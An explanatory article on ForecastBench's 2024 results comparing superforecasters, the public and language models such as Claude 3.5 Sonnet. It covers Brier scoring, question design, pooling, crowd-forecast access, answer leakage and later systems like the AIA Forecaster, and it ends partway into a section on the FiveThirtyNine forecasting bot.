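# ForecastBench's 2024 result: superforecasters outperform the best language models

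## How did ForecastBench compare people with language models in 2024?

ForecastBench scores people and language models on questions about events that have not yet happened. In 2024, a group of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in competitive tournaments) did better than the general public and every language model tested. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports error scores of 0.093 for the superforecasters, 0.107 for the public and 0.111 for the best model, where lower is better. The models tested were from mid-2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In July 2026 the organisation behind the test said that AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters, meaning that their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable.

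### The Institute and the superforecasters

That organisation is the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and more useful for decisions. Tegan McCaslin's *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute (we're hiring)* introduced it to the public in December 2022. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania and one of ForecastBench's authors. The Institute also convenes panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI progress, biological weapons and nuclear risk, according to its *About FRI*.

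The word "superforecaster" comes from Tetlock's earlier work. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, began sponsoring a tournament in which five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how Tetlock's group took its 60 top performers from the first year, roughly the top 2 per cent, and placed them in five elite teams of twelve for the second. They beat every other group by a wide margin. If luck had produced the first year's ranking, their results should have fallen back towards the average. Tetlock later called these forecasters superforecasters (Association for Psychological Science, *Superforecasters*).

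### Why ask questions that nobody can answer yet?

Earlier tests of AI forecasting mostly used questions with known answers. For example, a researcher would take a model whose training data supposedly stopped before the end of 2023, ask it whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023, and check the answer against what happened. This is quick and inexpensive, but it depends on knowing the model's knowledge cut-off, the date its training data ends. Karger and colleagues point out that published cut-offs are estimates based on the first, largest stage of training, and that later stages can add newer facts. A model may therefore appear to predict an event that was already in its training data.

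They also complained that a fixed list of questions goes out of date once a new generation of models has a cut-off later than the answers, and that developers' financial interest in good benchmark results gives them a reason to tune a model to a public test. ForecastBench prevents answers from leaking into training data by asking only about events that have not happened yet, and it keeps the test current by drawing new questions every two weeks. The drawback is that results take time, and some questions from the first round will not have an answer until 2034.

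### The Brier score

The benchmark grades every forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. A perfect score is 0, and answering 0.5 to every question gives 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
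|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Squaring the error penalises confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who moves from 0.8 to 0.95 improves the score by less than 0.04 if the event happens and worsens it by more than 0.26 if it does not. The move improves the expected score only when the event is more than 87.5 per cent likely.

More generally, suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *f*. The score that the forecaster should expect is

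*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term on the right does not depend on the report. The first is zero when *f* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. With a true belief of 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, while 0.95 gives about 0.18 and 0.5 gives 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if only the forecaster's true belief gives the best expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

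Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that would encourage forecasters to be honest rather than game the score. In Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, he warned that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". His original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the ForecastBench score for a yes-or-no question. This difference matters when comparing ForecastBench scores with those in the tournament papers. For example, Mellers and colleagues give 0.02 as the score for a 90 per cent forecast that comes true, which would be 0.01 on ForecastBench.

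A Brier score depends partly on how predictable the questions are. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations. ForecastBench therefore compared people and models in 2024 on 200 questions that both groups answered.

### The questions

An automated system updates ForecastBench's bank of questions every night from nine sources. Four of these are prediction markets or forecasting platforms: Metaculus, Manifold Markets, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Questions from these four are called market questions, and forecasters give a single probability for each. One Metaculus question was whether a politician in a G20 country would claim before 2025 to have lost a major election because of a deepfake (a fabricated image, video or recording). The crowd forecast, which is the probability shown on the platform,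 was 29 per cent on 12 July 2024.

The remaining five sources are collections of data: ACLED, which records armed conflict and protests; FRED, for US economic statistics; DBnomics, which gathers series from statistical agencies and other public providers; Yahoo! Finance; and Wikipedia. The system uses templates to write questions from these sources, which are called dataset questions. One asked whether the daily average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, in northern France, would be higher on a later date than on 21 July 2024. Forecasters give eight probabilities for each dataset question, one for each of eight dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead. Only the 7-day and 30-day answers were known in time for the first results.

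In 2024 the bank held 6,435 questions, about half of them from ACLED, a conflict dataset. A small language model had sorted them by topic and removed poor ones like "Heads or tails?" The system drew 1,000 questions from the bank for the models, spread across sources and topics so that conflict data would not dominate. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), the slides for a 2025 conference talk, gives the split as 250 market questions, 250 dataset questions and 500 combination questions.

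A combination question pairs two questions from the same source, and the forecaster gives the probability of each joint outcome: both events happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. The hard part is judging how the two events are related. A record high for the US stock market is largely unrelated to Spain winning the next men's World Cup but clearly related to a US recession. A pair of dataset questions requires four probabilities at each of eight dates, so the forecasts add up quickly, and Karger and colleagues count about 11,250 per model for one question set.

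ForecastBench's human question set contained 200 of the 1,000 questions given to language models. Half were market questions and half were dataset questions, with no combination questions. Expert forecasters are expensive, so ForecastBench used their time for the standard questions.

ForecastBench fixed both question sets at midnight on 12 July 2024, ten days before forecasts were due at the end of 21 July. The surveys of people ran during those ten days. Under the rules, teams receive the models' questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves little time to game the benchmark and makes it impractical to have humans secretly answer 1,000 questions.

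### The two groups of people

Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants. Three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national group, 31 per cent, lived in South Africa. Participants first took a short introductory survey, which the researchers also used to screen out suspicious entries. In the main survey, which paid $10, each person spent about an hour on 20 questions drawn at random from the 200 and wrote a reason for each forecast. Every question received at least 40 forecasts, and the average was 49. The survey page showed the background to each question, the rules for settling it and the latest recorded value, so a person who got the deepfake question saw the crowd's 29 per cent before entering a forecast.

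The 39 superforecasters had nine days and were each guaranteed $1,000, with bonuses for accuracy. Each first worked alone on 20 questions drawn at random from the same 200, and reported which search terms and web pages had been useful. About halfway through, the organisers opened a group stage in which the superforecasters could read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss each question, revise their forecasts, and take on questions beyond their original 20.

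Many superforecasters answered more questions than they were assigned. Each question received at least 3 superforecaster forecasts and an average of 8, but the assignments alone would have produced an average of only about 4. About half of the forecasts must therefore have been on questions the superforecasters chose themselves.

For both groups, Karger and colleagues took the median probability on each question and scored the resulting 200 sets of answers as the work of a single forecaster. Their appendix makes this method clear, although at one point they write of the "median superforecaster participant", which sounds like the score of a middle-ranked member of the group.

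A group's median forecast can score much better than its members do individually. Suppose three people forecast the same three events, all of which happen. Each person gives a probability of 0.3 to one event, a different one for each person, and 0.9 to the other two. Each person's Brier score is 0.17. Two of the three forecasts for each event are 0.9, so the median is always 0.9 and scores 0.01. Real forecasters share many of their mistakes, so the gain is rarely this large, but the headline 0.093 is the score of a pooled forecast, not of a typical superforecaster working alone.

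### The models and their prompts

Karger and colleagues tested 17 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Qwen, ranging from older systems such as GPT-3.5 to the best available in summer 2024. They gave the models no extra training in forecasting and varied what the prompts included.

The simplest prompt asked for a probability straight away. A second, the "scratchpad" prompt, asked the model to restate the question, list reasons for no and for yes, rate their strength, weigh them up, give a first probability, check it for over- or underconfidence, and only then give the final number. A third added recent news to the scratchpad prompt. The researchers gathered the news with a retrieval system in which one language model writes search queries, a news service returns articles, and further model calls rank the articles by relevance and summarise them. They did not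 use this third prompt with models limited to 8,000 tokens (units of text, each a word or part of a word), because the articles would not have fitted.

The researchers also ran each of these three versions with and without the crowd forecast on market questions. They call this forecast a "freeze value" because it dates from the day the question set was fixed. For the deepfake question, a model with the freeze value was given the Metaculus crowd's forecast of 29 per cent, which it could adopt, adjust or ignore. The rankings list each pairing of a model with a prompt separately, so the same model appears several times.

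ForecastBench also combined forecasts from several models, since groups of people tend to forecast better than individuals. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were each given three prompts written by superforecasters, which produced nine forecasts per question. These were combined in three ways, one of which was to take the median.

### From forecasts to one number

A forecaster's overall score gives equal weight to its average score on dataset forecasts and its average score on market forecasts. Otherwise dataset questions would dominate, because each one yields a forecast for every date that has come due. The first comparison had 210 dataset forecasts and 77 market forecasts, so each market forecast counted about 2.7 times as much as each dataset forecast. If a model gave no usable answer, the researchers filled in 0.5 on a dataset question and the crowd forecast on a market question,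 though the leading models answered every question.

Dataset questions have yes-or-no answers that are simple to determine once the relevant data, such as the temperature at Abbeville, are on record. Market questions can stay open for months or years, and Karger and colleagues did not want to wait that long. Until the platform settled a question, they used the previous day's crowd forecast in place of the outcome, reasoning that crowd forecasts tend to become more accurate as the deadline approaches.

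If someone had answered 0.40 to the deepfake question while the crowd was still at 0.29, the provisional score would be 0.11 squared, or about 0.012. The score would rise to 0.16 if Metaculus resolved the question as no, and to 0.36 if it resolved it as yes. The score on an open question measures how far a forecast is from the crowd's, so it can change more than tenfold when the question resolves.

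## What did the first results show, and how did the numbers change?

The superforecasters came first in the preprint that Karger and colleagues released in September 2024, and by a wider margin in the version they presented in April 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. Both versions score the same forecasts, which people and models submitted by 21 July 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result of any language model, using the scratchpad prompt with the crowd forecast included.

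| Forecaster | Preprint: dataset | Preprint: market | Preprint: overall | ICLR: dataset | ICLR: market | ICLR: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.093 | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.107 | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.155 | 0.067 | 0.111 | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

### Why did the same forecasts get new scores?

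The preprint scored dataset questions only at 7 and 30 days. The ICLR version added the 90-day and 180-day answers, which raised the number of dataset forecasts from 210 to 422. More market questions had also resolved by then, so their actual outcomes replaced the crowd forecasts used as stand-ins.

Dataset scores improved for all three forecasters, so the longer-range forecasts must have been more accurate. If the 7-day and 30-day scores stayed the same, the added forecasts averaged about 0.10 for the superforecasters, 0.12 for Claude and 0.14 for the public. Some dataset questions ask whether a figure will be higher on a later date than it was in July, and seasons or steady trends can make the distant dates easier to predict, which is surprising because the near future is usually easier. For the Abbeville temperature question, the 7-day date was 28 July and the 180-day date was 17 January.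 A January day in northern France will almost certainly be colder than a July day, while the warmer of two July days is hard to predict.

Market scores got worse for all three. The public scored better than the superforecasters in the preprint (0.048 against 0.051) but worse in the ICLR version (0.089 against 0.074). An invented example shows how the order can change. Suppose the crowd forecast on a question is 0.29, the public's median is 0.30 and the superforecasters' median is 0.10. While the question is open, the public scores 0.0001 and the superforecasters score 0.036. If the event then fails to happen, the public's score becomes 0.09 and the superforecasters' becomes 0.01.

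A forecaster who stays close to the crowd therefore scores very well until the outcomes are known. The preprint's rankings include an "imputed forecaster", which repeats the crowd forecast on every market question. It scored 0.037 on those questions, better than the superforecasters, the public or Claude.

Some rise in the market scores was to be expected. Suppose that the crowd forecast *c* is well calibrated, meaning that events to which the crowd gives 29 per cent happen 29 per cent of the time. A forecast *f* then has an expected final score of

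(*f* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*).

While a question is open, ForecastBench counts only the first term. When the question resolves, it adds the second, which is the same for every forecaster. The public's market score rose by 0.041 and Claude's by 0.040, but the superforecasters' rose by only 0.023. If nobody knew more than the crowd, all three scores should have risen by about the same amount. When the superforecasters disagreed with the crowd, they were probably on the right side of the crowd's forecast more often than the public or Claude. But the ICLR figure is based on only 76 market questions, and Karger and colleagues did not report a significance test for market questions alone, so luck may account for part of the difference.

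The use of crowd forecasts also explains an odd figure in the preprint. Answering 0.5 to every question should give a Brier score of 0.25, but the "always 0.5" entry scored 0.208. This was the average of about 0.25 on dataset questions and 0.165 on market questions. The market score was lower because unresolved questions were scored against crowd forecasts, which are closer to 0.5 than an outcome of 0 or 1 is. In a later revision of the preprint, which added the 90-day forecasts, the market score had risen to 0.184 and the overall score to 0.217. Both will reach 0.25 once every question has resolved.

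### How large was the gap?

Claude's score was 0.018 points (19 per cent) worse than the superforecasters' in the preprint and 0.026 points (27 per cent) worse in the ICLR version.

In the preprint, the superforecasters' score of 0.093 is what a forecaster would get by always giving a probability of 69.5 per cent to the outcome that occurred. Claude's score of 0.111 corresponds to 66.7 per cent. In the ICLR version, the equivalent figures are 69 per cent for the superforecasters and 65 per cent for Claude. The superforecasters beat the preprint's "always 0.5" entry by 0.115 points and Claude beat it by 0.097, so Claude achieved about 84 per cent of the superforecasters' improvement over that entry.

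Karger and colleagues also counted how often each forecaster was more accurate than the superforecasters. Claude was more accurate on 33 per cent of questions in the preprint and 31 per cent in the ICLR version. For the public, the figure fell from 30 to 22 per cent. In the preprint, GPT-4 was more accurate than the superforecasters on 37 per cent of questions, a higher share than Claude's, but its overall Brier score of 0.113 was slightly worse than Claude's. This can happen because the Brier score also depends on the size of each error.

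### Could the gap be due to chance?

The scores depend partly on which questions were asked, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals allow for this. In the preprint, they run from 0.073 to 0.112 for the superforecasters and from 0.090 to 0.132 for Claude. The difference between the two is statistically significant even though the intervals overlap. Karger and colleagues report a p-value of 0.01, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap this large would turn up in only about one set of questions in a hundred. In the ICLR version, the intervals still overlap, but the p-value is below 0.001.

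The intervals and the p-value answer different questions. A forecaster's interval is wide mainly because some questions are much harder than others. But hard questions tend to be hard for everyone, so much of that variation disappears when two forecasters are compared question by question. Here are invented Brier scores for two forecasters, A and B, on four questions:

| Question | A | B | B's score minus A's |
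|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Karger and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. A computer draws a new set of questions at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two forecasters on that set. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference depends on which questions were asked. In the example, A's average could range from 0.01 (if the computer drew question 1 four times) to 0.39 (if it drew question 4 four times), and B's from 0.02 to 0.42. Those ranges overlap almost completely, but A is ahead in every possible draw, by between 0.01 and 0.03.

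Claude did better than the superforecasters on about a third of the questions. The p-value fell between versions because the gap between them grew and the number of dataset forecasts doubled. The test treats the questions as independent, and if they are not, the true p-values are higher.

### Did the models match the public?

Karger and colleagues write that the best models performed "only roughly as well as" the median forecast of the public. The overall scores were close, at 0.107 for the public and 0.111 for Claude in the preprint, and later 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for Claude. But the p-values in the rankings compare each forecaster only with the superforecasters, who came first, so they show that the public and Claude were both less accurate than the superforecasters, not how the two compare with each other.

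Even a finding of no significant difference between them would not have shown that they were equal, since a test can miss a real difference when the sample is small. To show equality, the researchers would have had to choose a margin they considered negligible, such as 0.005 points, and show that the true difference was very likely smaller.

Claude and the public nearly tied because, in both versions, Claude did better on dataset questions and the public did better on market questions. If the ICLR version weighted every forecast equally, instead of weighting the two question types equally, Claude would be ahead of the public, with a score of about 0.133 against 0.143. The superforecasters would still be first, at about 0.111.

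It is also unclear which model was best. Karger and colleagues ranked the models separately on all 1,000 questions, including the combination questions that people had not answered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 0.123 and GPT-4 Turbo second with 0.126, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.096). GPT-4o scored 0.128, which was significantly different from Claude's score.

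### News articles and combined forecasts

Giving the models recent news generally did not improve their forecasts. On the questions that people also answered, adding news to Claude's best prompt worsened its score from 0.111 to 0.115 in the preprint, and from 0.122 to 0.127 in the ICLR version. GPT-4o did slightly better with news in the ICLR version, scoring 0.133 instead of 0.137. On the full set of 1,000 questions, news made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro all worse. Claude ranked first on that set without news, scoring 0.123, and its score of 0.143 with news was significantly worse (p < 0.001).

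These results apply to one way of finding news. The retrieval system used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than the ones making the forecasts, to rank and summarise the articles. It assessed relevance from each article's title and first 250 tokens, so it could have missed useful details further down. The prompts in these comparisons also included the crowd forecast, which may already have reflected the same news.

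Combining the forecasts of several models did not help either. On the full question set, the three combined forecasts scored between 0.155 and 0.157, much worse than Claude alone. They scored well on market questions, at about 0.07, but at least 0.242 on dataset questions, barely better than forecasting 50% every time.

### Combination questions

The gap between people and models was much larger when the comparison included combination questions, which ask about two events together. The people surveyed had not answered any of these, so Karger and colleagues calculated answers from the respondents' forecasts for each event, treating the events as independent. For example, if the superforecasters gave a 40 per cent chance to a stock market record and a 30 per cent chance to a recession, their calculated probability of both happening would be 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent.

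This puts people at a disadvantage, because a real forecaster would know that a record is less likely in a recession and would give a lower figure. They still came out well ahead. These scores cover the standard questions together with the combination questions for which people had forecast both parts:

| | Preprint | ICLR version |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.068 | 0.076 |
| General public | 0.083 | 0.096 |
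| Best model | 0.119 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.130 (GPT-4o) |

Only one of a pair's four joint outcomes can happen, so a forecaster who knows nothing can give each outcome 25 per cent and get an average Brier score of 0.1875. On a standard question, the same forecaster would answer 50 per cent and get 0.25. The superforecasters' lower scores here than in the main comparison therefore do not show that they found combination questions easier.

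In another comparison in the preprint, Karger and colleagues scored the models the same way as the people, ignoring the models' direct answers about joint outcomes and multiplying their forecasts for the separate questions. The best model, GPT-4, then scored 0.086, and Claude's best score with any prompt was 0.088. The superforecasters' lead over the best model shrank from 0.051 to 0.018, the same as on the standard questions alone, so about two-thirds of the gap came from how the models judged joint outcomes. Claude would have done better by multiplying its own forecasts, even though that ignores any connection between the events. Nobody asked the superforecasters to judge those connections, so it is unknown how well they would have done.

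## How fair was the comparison?

Both sides had advantages in the 2024 test. The superforecasters worked as a group and could search the web for days, while each model answered alone from a fixed prompt. But the best models' prompts included the crowd forecast.

### A group against single models

Scoring a group's median against one model favours the people, because pooling cancels some of their errors. For a group's mean forecast, the gain follows an exact rule. If *n* forecasters give probabilities *fᵢ* with mean *m*, and the outcome is *o*, then

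average of (*fᵢ* − *o*)² = (*m* − *o*)² + average of (*fᵢ* − *m*)².

The last term is the variance of the forecasts, so the more the members disagree, the more their mean improves on the average member. For example, forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for an event that happens have an average Brier score of about 0.117. Their mean, 0.7, scores 0.09, which is lower by the variance of about 0.027.

The median does not follow this rule exactly, but the two methods gave similar results for the superforecasters. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) rescored the July 2024 forecasts in *AIA Forecaster*, and the superforecasters' median scored 0.111 and their mean 0.112. (These scores weight every forecast equally, so they are higher than ForecastBench's overall score of 0.096.) The public's median scored 0.145 and its mean 0.159.

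The rule also gives a rough idea of how much pooling could matter. In the ICLR version, Claude trailed the superforecasters by 0.026. The average superforecaster would have done no better than Claude if the group's forecasts on a typical question had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, since 0.16 squared is about 0.026. The group stage probably narrowed this spread, but it could still be that wide on hard questions. The result is therefore good evidence of how a panel of superforecasters performs, but only weak evidence of how one would perform alone.

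Karger and colleagues pooled the models as well, which is the natural remedy, but their ensemble did much worse than Claude alone. None of its three versions made the top 50 on the questions that people answered, where the 50th entry scored 0.165.

Pooling does not easily explain those results. On the dataset questions in the full set of 1,000, the ensemble scored 0.242 or worse, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude and GPT-4o scored 0.186, 0.190 and 0.211 when each used just one of the superforecasters' prompts. On market questions, the ensemble scored about 0.07, far better than the same three entries, which scored 0.124 to 0.131. Missing forecasts would produce this pattern. ForecastBench replaces missing answers with 0.5 on dataset questions, which scored 0.25, and with the crowd forecast on market questions, which scored 0.048. An ensemble with many missing forecasts would score close to those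 figures. This explanation is a guess based on the scores, but it is a reason not to conclude that pooling fails for models.

Other evidence suggests that combining forecasts brings a modest gain. Alur and colleagues ran a newer model ten times on each question, and the median of the ten forecasts scored 0.114, compared with 0.118 for a single run. Repeated runs of one model share many mistakes, so a more varied ensemble might gain more. Karger and colleagues cite a 2023 tournament in which an ensemble of 12 models rivalled human forecasters, but the tournament had too few questions to give a precise result.

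### Who could see the crowd forecast?

The leading models in 2024 all had the crowd forecast in their prompts. Claude did clearly worse without it, as the ICLR scores show:

| Forecaster | Dataset | Market | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the crowd forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
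| Imputed forecaster (copies the crowd forecast) | 0.250 | 0.073 | 0.162 |

Claude's two entries differ only on the market questions, because dataset questions have no crowd forecast. Without the crowd forecast, the superforecasters' lead would have been 0.040 instead of 0.026.

The human forecasters also had the crowd forecast, and their survey page linked to the market, so they could look up the current figure. Including the 12 July figure in the models' prompts made the comparison more even, but the humans still had an advantage because the models had no later figure.

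That advantage may have been large. Politics was the largest topic among the market questions in the bank, and in those days a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump (13 July) and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race (21 July). The imputed forecaster, which uses the crowd forecast from the due date, scored 0.073 on market questions, while Alur and colleagues report 0.096 for copying the price in the models' prompts. The newer prices probably explain much of the difference, though the two teams may also have scored the questions at different times.

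On either figure, Claude would have done better on market questions by copying the crowd forecast. Despite their research, the superforecasters did no better on these questions than someone who copied the crowd forecast on the due date.

Claude would not have come first even if it had copied the crowd perfectly. If it had kept its own dataset forecasts and used the due-date crowd forecast for every market question, its overall score would have been the average of 0.138 and 0.073, or about 0.106, which is 0.010 behind the superforecasters. In the preprint, the same strategy would have scored 0.096 against their 0.093, but many market questions were still open then, and ForecastBench scored those against the crowd's own forecasts.

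Later models did learn to copy the market prices in their prompts. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's market forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Its forecast matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 had the best market score of any model on the leaderboard at the time, ahead of several newer models.

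When a model copies the crowd forecast, its score mostly measures the crowd's accuracy. Bastani and colleagues therefore also rank models that receive no crowd forecast and use no outside tools. On market questions, the best scores in that ranking were improving by 0.036 points a year, compared with 0.015 when models could see the prices, so copying had hidden more than half of the progress.

### Could better search have closed the gap?

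The 2024 models had simple prompts and a basic news search, which also favoured the human forecasters. A superforecaster could look up the weather forecast for Abbeville, read it and search again, while the models' search tool ran a fixed set of queries and returned summaries. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that basic prompts without news probably understate what models can do.

The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, is the most direct test of this doubt. It runs mainly on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and it works in stages:

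1. Ten copies of the model research the question separately. Each chooses its own searches and can follow up on what it finds.
2. A supervisor, which is another copy of the model, looks for points on which the ten disagree and runs more searches to settle them. If it has high confidence in its revised forecast, the system uses that forecast. Otherwise it keeps the average of the ten.
3. The system moves the result away from 50 per cent, because language models tend to hedge.

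The last step is a form of Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction. It turns a probability *p* into

*p*^√3 / (*p*^√3 + (1 − *p*)^√3),

so 70 per cent becomes 81 per cent and 30 per cent becomes 19 per cent.

On the July 2024 questions, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). If the 498 forecasts in that test are the 422 dataset and 76 market forecasts in the ICLR version, weighting the two groups equally, as ForecastBench does, would give the system about 0.094 and the superforecasters about 0.096. Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' median as well, and their system stayed ahead even with the adjustment that suited the superforecasters best.

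They also compared different ways of searching, leaving out the supervisor and the final adjustment:

| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Fixed queries, provider B | 0.1217 |
| Model chooses its searches, provider B | 0.1182 |
| Fixed queries, provider A | 0.1174 |
| Model chooses its searches, provider A | 0.1140 |

Fixed queries with the weaker provider barely helped, which fits the 2024 finding that adding news did not improve the models' forecasts. Giving a model the crowd forecast can partly make up for a lack of news. On market questions, o3 without search improved from 0.116 to 0.103 when given the market price. With search, it scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it.

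This does not show that a model from July 2024 could have matched the superforecasters. On the same scale, the best 2024 entry scored 0.133 and o3 by itself scored 0.122, so over 40 per cent of the improvement came from using a newer model.

### Did the answers leak?

Bridgewater's researchers ran their test in 2025, when the answers to many of the questions were already online. They told the search providers to ignore anything published after July 2024, but web pages can change after publication. A search about the fashion company Tapestry, with a cut-off of 21 July 2024, returned its share price from July 2025. Another search showed that the chess player Arjun Erigaisi had passed a rating of 2800 in December 2024. ForecastBench includes questions about share prices and chess ratings, so such leaks can reveal an answer.

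Alur and colleagues used a language model to flag leaks and estimated that 1.65 per cent of search results contained one. The true rate may be slightly higher, because when they checked 502 results by hand, they found leaks in 9 of the 421 that the model had passed as clean, or about 2 per cent. A forecast draws on many searches, so leaks in a small share of searches can affect a larger share of questions. When they tried a different model on another set of questions, 17 per cent of its searches returned leaks, affecting 57 per cent of the questions.

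They then measured the leaks' effect on a version of the system without the supervisor or the final adjustment. Removing every flagged response changed its score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Assuming a forecast of 50 per cent on every question with five or more flags gave a score of 0.1166. The system's lead over the superforecasters was about 0.003, so neither change would have erased it. These checks cannot account for leaks that the flagging missed.

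A live test avoids the problem. In August 2025 the system forecast the outcomes of open prediction markets, 64 of which closed within days. On those it scored 0.100, against 0.111 for the market price. That is encouraging, but 64 questions are too few to show whether the system is more accurate than the market, and no superforecasters took part.

### One set of questions from one month

The 2024 comparison uses a single round of 200 yes-or-no questions. The ICLR version scored only 76 market questions, which count for half of the overall score, so one confident mistake on them can matter. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 90 per cent scores 0.81 and one who gave it 10 per cent scores 0.01. That one question separates their overall scores by about 0.005, a fifth of the gap between Claude and the superforecasters.

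The paired bootstrap allows for this kind of luck, but it treats the questions as independent, and some are clearly related. For example, ForecastBench includes questions on whether temperatures at Abbeville and Lille, which are in the same part of France, will be higher than on 21 July 2024. If that day was unusually warm in the region, the answer to both is more likely to be no. Share prices also tend to rise and fall together.

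Suppose, for illustration, that the questions come in groups of four, and that the differences between two forecasters' scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The variance of the average difference is then 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5 times its value under the test's assumption of independence. A p-value of 0.01, as in the preprint, would become about 0.10, and one of 0.001 would become about 0.04.

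Karger and colleagues acknowledge that related questions could make them overconfident. They think this is unlikely to change the interpretation because their questions come from such varied sources and subjects, and they hope to study it in future work. Variety helps, but questions from the same source are still linked. The lower p-value in the ICLR version is more reassuring, because the result could remain significant even with a fair amount of correlation.

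The bootstrap also redraws only the questions, so it doesn't account for the chance that a different panel of superforecasters might have scored better or worse. Some questions had only three superforecaster forecasts. Nor does the bootstrap correct for how Claude's entry was chosen, as the best of dozens of combinations of model and prompt. Choosing the winner after seeing the scores tends to inflate its score, which favours the models.

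The result may not carry over to other kinds of questions either. The answers to the dataset questions came at most 180 days after the forecasts, so the test did not cover forecasts several years ahead. Bastani and colleagues note that the benchmark also leaves out multiple-choice questions and numerical estimates, such as estimates of next year's economic growth.

Which forecaster wins can depend on the questions. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AIA Forecaster beat the market price, scoring 0.075 against 0.096 (lower is better). Alur and colleagues then built a harder set of 1,610 questions from 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology. On that set, the market price scored 0.111 and beat the AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.126.

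### Which doubts could have reversed the ranking?

In the ICLR version, access to the crowd forecast could have changed the size of the gap between Claude and the superforecasters, but not which of them did better. Claude does worse without the crowd forecast, and it would still have come second if it had copied the crowd's due-date figure exactly.

Pooling and better search could have brought a 2024 model very close to the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues report results that imply scores on dataset questions of about 0.124 for o3 alone and 0.113 for the full AIA Forecaster, an improvement of 0.011. If Claude had improved as much on those questions and copied the due-date crowd forecast on the rest, it would have scored about 0.100 overall. The superforecasters would still have led with 0.096, but a different draw of questions could easily have reversed a lead that small.

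Chance is an unlikely explanation for the superforecasters' lead over the models as Karger and colleagues ran them, unless the questions were much more closely related than they appear. The lead could most easily reverse in a comparison the test did not make, between Claude and a typical superforecaster working alone.

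## How was the result read, and does it still hold?

ForecastBench's first results appeared on 30 September 2024, during a debate over whether AI could already forecast better than people. Three weeks earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine.

### The dispute over FiveThirtyNine

The bot ran on GPT-4o. It searched for news and opinion articles, summarised the facts, weighed reasons for and against, and gave a probability within seconds. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024), Phan, Zeng and colleagues tested it on 177 Metaculus questions about events after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended. Because the answers were already known, they limited its search to articles published before a set date. The bot got 87.7 per cent of the questions right, give or take 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd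 got 87.0 per cent. The researchers reasoned that a bot that matches a crowd is superhuman, because crowds usually beat individual forecasters.

The bot's lead amounts to about one question in 177. Accuracy is also a crude measure, because it counts any forecast on the correct side of 50 per cent as right, whether it was 51 or 99 per cent.

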